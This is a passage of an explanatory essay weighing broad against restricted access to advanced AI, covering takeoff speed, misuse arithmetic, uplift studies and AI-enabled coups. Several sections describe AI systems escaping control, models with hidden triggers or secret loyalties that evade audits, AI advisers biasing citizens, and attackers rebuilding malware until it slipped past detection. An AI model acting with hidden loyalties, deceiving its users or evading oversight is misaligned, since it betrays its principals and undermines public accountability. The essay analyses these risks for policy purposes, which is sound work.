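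Some people may prefer that power over AI depend on computing power, rather than on a single laboratory making a critical discovery and keeping it, as in Bostrom's scenario, because computing power is spread over many countries and governments can control some of it. But the result is a balance among those already powerful. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded research commons would have less money than the largest AI companies, but he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the companies had overlooked.

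Bostrom also described a case in which sharing would make a monopoly more likely. Suppose that powerful computers are already plentiful and that superintelligence needs only one more idea. If every developer works in secret, each has to make all the discoveries itself, which gives a large organisation a big advantage. If everyone shares what they know, a small group has a better chance of finding the last idea and gaining sole control of superintelligence. The very high cost of training the best models today makes this less likely, though a much cheaper method could change that.

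The argument may not require equal power. A newspaper with a few good models might be able to obtain and understand the evidence needed to expose wrongdoing by a far richer company. Defending against attacks is harder. Altman's comparison with Dr. Evil depends on well-meaning people being able to stop an attack or limit the damage, and no number of friendly AIs will help if one cheap attack does irreversible harm.

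### Many eyes and shared flaws

The claim that many people will find the errors has a stronger argument behind it than its defenders usually give. Bostrom pointed out that developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their AI is capable, because it either does the task or doesn't. They get much less about whether it is safe, so they are more prone to wishful thinking there. Outsiders can correct for this, and they may also be more willing than the developer to work on safety, since it benefits everyone.

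Safety research doesn't require giving everyone the model. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques was clearly good, and that outside researchers should be able to contribute if developers could arrange it without disclosing too much else. A few hundred independent specialists with deep access might find more faults than millions of customers with a chatbot, provided the developer didn't choose only specialists friendly to it.

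More eyes also do nothing about a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. Brockman's argument treats AI systems as extensions of the people who use them, and Alexander objected that this takes for granted that people can control them. Bostrom considered the hope that other AIs would hem in any AI that escaped control. He thought this "quite problematic", because AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw. Openness could make that more likely, since laboratories would reuse each other's code instead of inventing their own. (He noted that the existence of many competing humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet.)

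Even AIs with different goals might not keep a stable balance. Bostrom imagined them competing for human customers as companies do, and asked who would enforce the law among them. Without a state strong enough to do so, people might seek safety as the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe did, by siding with whichever great power seemed likely to win. So broad access needs working public institutions, which it can help but not replace.

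### A closer race

Sharing makes it harder for one developer to monopolise AI, but it also makes it harder for any developer to be careful, because rivals are close behind. Bostrom gives the example of a team that has finished a very capable AI and needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. A team with a year's lead can wait that long. If ten others have nearly the same system, pausing may hand the lead to one of them, and the more teams there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without safeguards. A team would face the same problem if a safety measure made its AI a hundred times slower.

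Alexander's essay, which prompted Sutskever's case for becoming less open, makes a similar point with two characters. Dr. Good will test an AI for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first and can use whatever Dr. Good publishes. Alexander concludes that open publication lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who was campaigning for open AI, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing and wanted public opinion to turn against secret projects of that size. Hibbard was right about the scale. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, which rules out most careless individuals but not careless companies or governments.

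Bostrom weighed these effects and tentatively concluded that closer competition was probably bad for humanity's chances of survival, though he saw a lower risk of monopoly as good in itself. His conclusion mostly concerns openness about science and source code. Selling access to a finished model gives rivals much less help, so it puts less pressure on developers to hurry, but it is also a weaker check on the company's power because the company keeps control of the model.

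Keeping AI models secret has not led to much more caution. The leading American companies kept their best models closed, but open-weight developers were still only months behind. Secrecy gives a leading company more time for safety work only if its lead is long and it chooses to use the lead for that purpose.

Bostrom also considered being open at first and closing later, roughly what Sutskever had recommended to OpenAI's founders. That avoids some of the danger at the end, but he noted that it removes one of the main reasons for openness, because a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a reliable promise to keep sharing.

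### Why a hard takeoff would leave no time

Alexander's best-known objection is that AI might improve too quickly for broad access to help. In his example of such a "hard takeoff", an AI was as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. Giving everyone their own AI would then do little good, because the first useful AI would so soon be beyond anyone's control. Alexander accepted that if AI improved slowly, many roughly equal systems would exist, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense.

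He expected a jump for two main reasons. First, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons, so a small difference in intelligence can have huge effects. Second, once researchers had the basic principles, they might reach superintelligence by simulating ten times as many neurons.

He also argued that openness is either unnecessary or harmful. If a company gains power slowly, the government will notice and step in, as it threatened to do with Microsoft. If the company gains power too fast for the government to respond, the world is in a hard takeoff, and publishing the research would only help someone with bad intentions.

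The dilemma is too simple because it assumes a government that is willing and able to act. It leaves out the case where the government is itself the group with the AI. A government can also notice a company's growing power and still fail to restrain it, if the company's AI is better than anything the officials have. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about accountability matters most in these cases, since it applies to slow progress as well as fast.

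The record since 2015 also counts against the kind of jump Alexander described. Adding zeros to effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, turned out to be slow and expensive. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 100,000 to a million times as much of it as GPT-2. That increase took about four years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did come with AI, in November 2026, but it followed years of steadily stronger public models, and several companies and countries had systems close to the best.

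Those years gave institutions some time to adapt, but they may not have enough in future. Howard wrote in 2023 that "We have time", citing a forecast that gave transformative AGI less than a 1 per cent chance by 2043. That now looks badly overconfident. To show why institutions might not keep up, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, while people still think and negotiate at the usual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

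### When AI does the research

There is now more evidence for a different route to a hard takeoff. If AI systems can do most AI research, they can help build better systems, which then do the research faster. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less. In September 2026 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic warned of this in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They cited Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. They also warned that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, which the balance between many agents is supposed to prevent.

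Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the answer depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the workforce. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before.

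If *r* is 1, the workforce has doubled as well, so the next doubling takes just as long. If *r* is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, and the next doubling takes half as long, the one after that a quarter, and so on. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson also consider how the process could slow even when *r* is high, because researchers may need more and more computing power to find better algorithms and because training each new system takes time.

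The best outside look at a real company is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR reported significant uncertainty because much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

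Public models have also been improving faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. They measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involved software.

There are still good reasons for doubt. Twice the earlier speed is far short of years of progress in a month. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next takes this kind of judgement, and if AI remains poor at it, the need for human researchers will limit the pace.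 The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

The balance of power depends more on the size of the lead than on the speed of progress. Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models lag by 4.4 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. With the same lag, they could handle tasks 2.3 times as long if the doubling time were 3.6 months, and about 21 times as long if it were one month.

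The 4.4-month lag could change. If rivals had equally good AI for their own research, they would speed up too, and the factor could stay at 1.7 however fast everyone went. The factor grows when the leader does its research with models that nobody else can use. Companies' own staff already get new models first, and this head start becomes much more valuable once the models do the research.

AI-driven research reopens Alexander's worry in a different form. The evidence makes it plausible that one company could pull away from close rivals within a year or so, mostly with systems it had never released, though it does not point to a cow-like AI becoming superintelligent in a month. Broad access to older products would not stop a company from pulling away like this. Giving rivals the research models might, but it would create the problem Bostrom described, because no company would then have a lead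 that gave it time to be cautious.

GovAI's paper recommends that governments place auditors inside the leading companies and require the companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. This would help outsiders notice a company's lead while they could still respond. METR's assessment shows how hard that may be when companies grant access voluntarily. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

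## How broad access multiplies the chances of misuse

Altman's answer about Dr. Evil relied on most people being good. Someone who wants to restrict AI can agree and still worry about the rest. If a billion people use a model and one in a hundred million would use it for mass murder, that is ten people, and the well-meaning majority has to stop all of them. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money. Broad access would give those ten people the same help as everyone else.

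### A one-in-a-billion risk, a billion times over

A small calculation shows how much the number of users matters. All its figures are invented.

Suppose N people use a powerful AI, and each has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that a particular person doesn't cause one is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

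With a billion users and a p of one in a billion, that comes to about 63 per cent a year. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, it falls to about 1 per cent. If only 50 people may use the AI, with the same p and no safeguards at all, it is about 0.000005 per cent, or one in 20 million. (This leaves out what 50 people might do to everyone else with an AI that nobody outside the group has.)

The result depends on users being independent and p being known, and neither is true in practice. Someone who finds a way round the safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people may get through in the same week. Nor does anyone know in advance whether a model makes a catastrophe feasible. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that it does, in which case each user's p is one in 100 million, and that otherwise p is zero. The average is still one in a billion, but the chance of at least one catastrophe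 drops from 63 per cent to about 10. If the model does make a catastrophe feasible, though, one would expect ten a year.

Almost everyone's chance of misusing the AI is close to zero, and a few people's is much higher. With a billion users, this variation barely changes the overall risk, which depends on the total of everyone's chances. It does affect how best to reduce that risk, because if a few thousand people account for nearly all the danger, keeping the AI from them would help almost as much as keeping it from everybody.

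The differences matter more among the 50. A developer would probably pick them for their skill in biology or computer security, so a dangerous person among them could do more harm than one picked at random. For the 50 to pose the same 1 per cent risk as the billion users with safeguards, each would need a p of one in 5,000. That seems very high for vetted people, but a qualification doesn't prove good intentions. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases of researchers who used Claude for advanced biology that could help develop weapons. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists got round the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, though Anthropic was unsure of their aims.

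Attackers can also use somebody else's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys from a victim and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attempts can stop a much smaller share of attackers, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a person who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer therefore needs to ban persistent offenders as well as refuse their requests.

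Lastly, the formula assumes that p is constant. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 39 per cent over 50 years if nothing changes, but better defences could lower the yearly risk long before then, and more capable models could raise it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating. By devastation he means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the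 world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know this before they did the research. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery. No government could have removed all the glass and metal. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people curious about the result would have destroyed many cities.

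The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and couldn't be deterred by punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, though hardly any of them have the means today.

A technology that is hard to use can still end civilisation if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

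Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of dangerous people would help much. Nobody knows whether a black ball would need one attacker or many thousands, so he spreads the probability evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, that is 5 to 10 per cent of the range, which matches his estimate of how much halving would reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attackers lower the number by two orders, which would reduce the risk by a third if the range is six orders. The simple calculation gives a much larger benefit, a fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, because it treats the danger from each user as known.

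He is more hopeful about screening people while a technology is new. If only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it, screening them could allow a few years to prepare other defences. The argument for releasing a dangerous AI capability to a few users first is similar. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own machines.

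Bostrom's general remedy is far more drastic. States would watch everyone closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, perhaps by making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but whoever ran such a system would have enormous power over everyone else.

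Bostrom is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. It's reasonable to ask for such data, but a black ball would be a break from the past, so a flat trend would be only limited reassurance.

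Hanson's demand for evidence also applies to the steps between misuse and disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. Showing that AI helps someone plan an attack doesn't show that they could carry it out, that the harm would spread, or that nobody could contain it.

### Patches and vaccines

Much of the risk from broad access depends on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. In software, defenders can often keep up. A company can use AI to find a flaw in its own program, fix it, and send the fix to millions of machines within days. Attacks that rely on the flaw then fail on every machine that has installed the update. Even a short head start can therefore help defenders a lot, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

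An engineered disease would be much harder to deal with. Doctors would have to notice the outbreak and identify its cause, and then someone would have to develop, test and mass-produce a vaccine and persuade people to take it. AI might greatly speed up the design, but even if everyone had the same AI, trials and manufacturing would take time, and people would keep infecting each other in the meantime.

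Bostrom advises slowing down dangerous technologies in such cases and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that the protection comes first. He admits that this won't work where protection will always be much harder than destruction.

Even for software, patching isn't enough, because defenders also have to detect intruders. In its misuse report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt any that had been caught until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detection methods faster than defenders can develop them.

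### How much AI helps novices with biology

Researchers call the extra ability that people get from AI "uplift", and they usually measure it against people who have only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best test in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. The AI models' safety filters were switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

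Too few people succeeded for the trial to measure AI's effect precisely, so this apparent lack of benefit is uncertain. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. People with AI got further on most intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

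Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that chatbots' inability to teach manual skill only partly explains why AI did not help novices more. They reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had made the right choices before starting the practical work, but only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was up to 41 per cent, not 21. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

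*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) similarly warns biosecurity professionals against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience.

AI has helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, just ten people did all the written and multiple-choice sets, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests people could get more from AI as they learn to use it.

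Tests of attack planning, which takes more than answering questions, have produced less alarming results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 non-experts wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and some with a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans improved that much, and the biological plans improved least. After the developers retrained the model and updated its filters, the radiological improvement also fell below the threshold. Most of the researchers worked for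 Amazon, which has an interest in the outcome, and nobody can safely test whether such plans would work.

These studies measure how much AI helps a typical novice. They don't measure p, because the many-users argument is about the most capable and determined person in a very large population. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. There is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary people into competent virologists, but much less evidence about what a trained person could do with the models of late 2026.

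### What attackers do with AI

Evidence about cyberattacks comes from real criminals and spies. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

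Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks. About 69 per cent used it to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already broken into. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, which fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more.

But the study cannot show how much AI contributed to this, because it has no comparison group of similar attackers who did not use AI. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

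Anthropic's later report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found lone operators and small criminal groups attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. In one case, an attacker collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The company chose its most notable cases, so they don't show what is typical.

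AI is clearly helping attackers hack real victims. The resulting theft, extortion and espionage are serious, but they fall far short of what Bostrom means by devastation. Misuse of biology could do much more harm, but the evidence that AI has made novices capable of it is weaker.

### Lowering the risk without closing access

Supporters of broad access can accept all this and still argue that developers should restrict only the dangerous uses. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it adopted protections aimed narrowly at certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution, and scientists went on using its models for ordinary biology. Developers can also restore some restricted uses for people they have verified. Guru and colleagues describe a programme that lets approved defenders continue cybersecurity work that Anthropic's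 safeguards would otherwise restrict.

Several imperfect safeguards can together provide strong protection. If a filter stops 90 per cent of attackers and later monitoring catches 90 per cent of those who remain, only 1 per cent get through. Anthropic lists such layers in a risk report, including real-time filters, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker skilled enough to fool the filter may also know how to avoid the monitoring.

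The evidence on how well safeguards work is mixed. Almost 90 per cent of the participants Zhang and colleagues asked said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards, although they were answering test questions and using models from 2025. Anthropic, however, found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Fable was publicly available for at most three months of the period Anthropic examined, and the company can only report what it detects.

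Safeguards like these are of little use with open weights, so the developer's main decision is whether to release the model at all. The usual test is how much danger the model adds to what people already have. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a small trial, run before Beam's release, of whether the model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3 in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial included no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

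This test makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release can seem to add little risk while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. Once such models are public, the remaining protection has to come from measures outside the AI, such as checks on who orders DNA, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. These would work against attackers whichever model they used, if any.

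## How restricted access could let a small group take power

With only 50 approved users, the chance of misuse was about one in 20 million a year, but that figure didn't include the risk that the 50 would act together against everyone else. If they alone had AI that could do the work of an army or a civil service, they might no longer need the soldiers and civil servants who could once have stopped them.

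### Why seizing power takes other people

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to guard the right buildings, officials to carry out unlawful orders, and millions of people to keep going to work. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Other large undertakings have also depended on many people's cooperation. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

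A coup can take very few active plotters. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, by a count that 80,000 Hours cites. Such small groups succeed when much larger forces don't intervene, perhaps because they fear bloodshed or can't tell who is winning. So protection against coups comes mainly from the many people who could stop one, and from the plotters' uncertainty about whether those people will. Mature democracies have almost never had coups.

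AI could make it easier for a small group to take power in two ways. A group with enough capable AI would need fewer helpers, and people who objected would have less power to stop it by refusing to cooperate. If machines did the work and the fighting, a general strike would achieve little and a regiment's refusal to fire would matter less.

AI would have this effect only if it could replace the people whose refusal could hinder a takeover, including some in the armed forces, and do so reliably enough for plotters to stake their lives on it. Speeding up office work would not be enough. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030, though one such system is far from an automated army.

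### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Here, a system is loyal to the person or group whose instructions or interests it puts first.

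An army that replaces soldiers with AI has to decide what the AI will do when a commander's order breaks the law. A human soldier can refuse. If the AI's designers build it to obey the head of state in all circumstances, nobody in the chain of command can still refuse. Leaders have an obvious reason to want this, and they can defend it as ordinary military discipline. Rivalry with another country may also push the armed forces to adopt AI before anyone has decided how it should respond to illegal orders.

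80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how an elected leader could use obedient AI for surveillance and law enforcement against the opposition. The leader could keep holding elections that no opponent could win, so the takeover might not look like a coup. The main reassurance is that this kind of obedience is hard to hide. Legislators can ask whom a military system obeys before they fund it, and generals and judges have their own reasons to object.

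A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. An AI system with one would seem to serve its buyer while secretly favouring someone else, such as the head of the company that made it. One company's models might run in ministries, banks and the armed forces, so tampering with them once could affect all of these institutions. If the models also helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

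Nobody has shown that this kind of loyalty could survive for years in a working government. Anthropic's researchers have shown that a model can behave normally until it meets a hidden trigger, and that the usual safety training may not remove the trigger. A trigger like this is much simpler than a system that looks for chances to help whoever it secretly serves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built models with narrow secret loyalties. Tests that looked only at the models' responses detected few of them, while checks on the training data worked much better.

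Developers can give auditors those data or let them study how the model works internally, but they can also refuse. And an auditor whose AI is far weaker than the developer's may miss what a stronger one would find.

Exclusive access gives a small group AI capabilities that those who could check its power lack. An AI that does what its users ask would be enough, without any tampering. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without oversight, they could start using it to gain power for themselves. Officials outside the company might not know that the model existed or what it could do.

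Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with superhuman ability in strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons development. An intelligence explosion inside one company would give its leaders a lead in all of these at once. To turn that lead into control of a country, the group would still have to obtain money, equipment and obedience from people who had not agreed to provide them, and those who hold power now would resist if they noticed. 80,000 Hours accepts that a group that seized one institution could still be far from making all the important decisions about the future.

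The group would also have to trust its AI, because people who suspect that a system might act against them have good reason not to rely on it for a coup. This safeguard weakens as researchers get better at making AI reliable.

### Wealth and influence

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. About half of the world's economic output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to workers as pay. If AI did most of their work, much of that money would go to whoever owned the AI. 80,000 Hours argues that this could change what governments want. A government now benefits from having healthy, educated citizens because they work and pay taxes. If a few AI companies supplied most of its revenue, it would have a stronger reason to please those companies. Economists have long made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue.

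Tax revenue is only one of several incentives for governments to look after their citizens. Citizens could still vote, and many governments support pensioners who no longer work. But elections every four or five years would be a slow way to correct a government if the economy changed radically between them.

A country or company might also outgrow everyone else. In an invented example, a country starts with half of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After about 20 years, it would have 99 per cent. To do this, the country would have to keep its technology from spreading for the whole period and give up some of the gains from trade. Its own factions would also have to trust one another not to do the same thing at home. 80,000 Hours considers the route speculative for these reasons.

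Influence over what people believe could make either process harder to stop. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with two hypothetical AI companies that want to merge. The president proposes to block the merger, but economic models produced by one company's AI predict that blocking it would be disastrous. When citizens ask their personal AI advisers, which the same two companies made, the advisers say the merger is in the national interest, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped.

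Nobody in this scenario has to give an unlawful order. A company might not even intend the bias, which could arise from training that nobody had checked for this danger. Courts would therefore find it hard to intervene, and the people who most need independent advice may not realise they lack it. Hadshar calls this the least studied of the routes to concentrated power and is unsure how well AI persuasion would work against people's ordinary scepticism.

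### What restrictions do to the gap

When a developer withholds a capability from the public to prevent misuse, its own staff usually keep it, which widens the gap between insiders and everyone who might want to check their power. 80,000 Hours says that tighter access to dangerous AI could be very good, but if done badly, it could leave only a few executives or officials with the most powerful capabilities.

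The gap in access matters more for some capabilities than for others. A filter on bioweapon design hardly affects judges or journalists, but they would lose a great deal if they could not use the best AI to read a million documents, test a company's economic claims or work out what a new law would allow.

Restricting AI capabilities is awkward in cybersecurity because finding a weakness in a system takes much the same skill whether someone wants to break in or check if others already have. An auditor looking for signs of tampering in government software may need the same capabilities that the developer has withheld.

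Restrictions also let whoever sets them pressure others. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls for judging access restrictions by their effect on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds. It also argues that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run. That conclusion is too general, because the harm depends on which capability the developer withholds and from whom.

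Many options lie between keeping a capability inside a company and giving it to a billion people. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. A legislature's staff could use these capabilities to check what a minister or company had told the legislature. A court could appoint an expert with AI as good as the defendant's. Auditors could search AI systems for hidden loyalties without being years behind the people who might have put them there.

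Rival firms have the money and skill to examine a competitor's claims, and a commercial reason to publish what they find. But they can also use what they learn to catch up, which brings back the problem of a close race. And if there are only a few large firms, they may prefer to collude rather than compete.

An ordinary account on the developer's service would not be enough for any of these bodies, because the company could see what they were investigating. They need to use models privately, with enough computing power for serious work, and preferably with a choice of models from more than one supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

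Which part of the state gets access also matters. If only the president's office and the security services have the best models, the courts and the legislature can't use them to check the president.

### How experts rank the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the concentration of power with other dangers, using a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can then revise their own.

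The study covered 24 risks, and experts judged the severity only of those they said they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation. For each risk they judged, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. The highest level, catastrophe, meant something like more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

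| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With practical measures | Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |

In the study, weapons and cyberattacks came first among the experts' concerns, and power centralisation second. Another concern, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm from what an AI can do, through misuse, accident or the AI's own behaviour. The uncertainty intervals for these three concerns overlap so much that the study gives little reason to rank any of them above the others.

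These categories only roughly match the two fears about access. The power centralisation category included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting anyone to seize a government. The weapons and cyberattacks category included states' own weapons programmes as well as misuse of chatbots by the public. The study also included no question about how either danger would change if developers restricted access.

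The percentages are probably less reliable than the ranking. Some participants volunteered, and volunteers for a survey of AI risks may worry about those risks more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. They also admit that their levels of harm may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million. Still, the study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk take the concentration of power about as seriously as misuse.

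### How much risk of abuse would cancel the benefit

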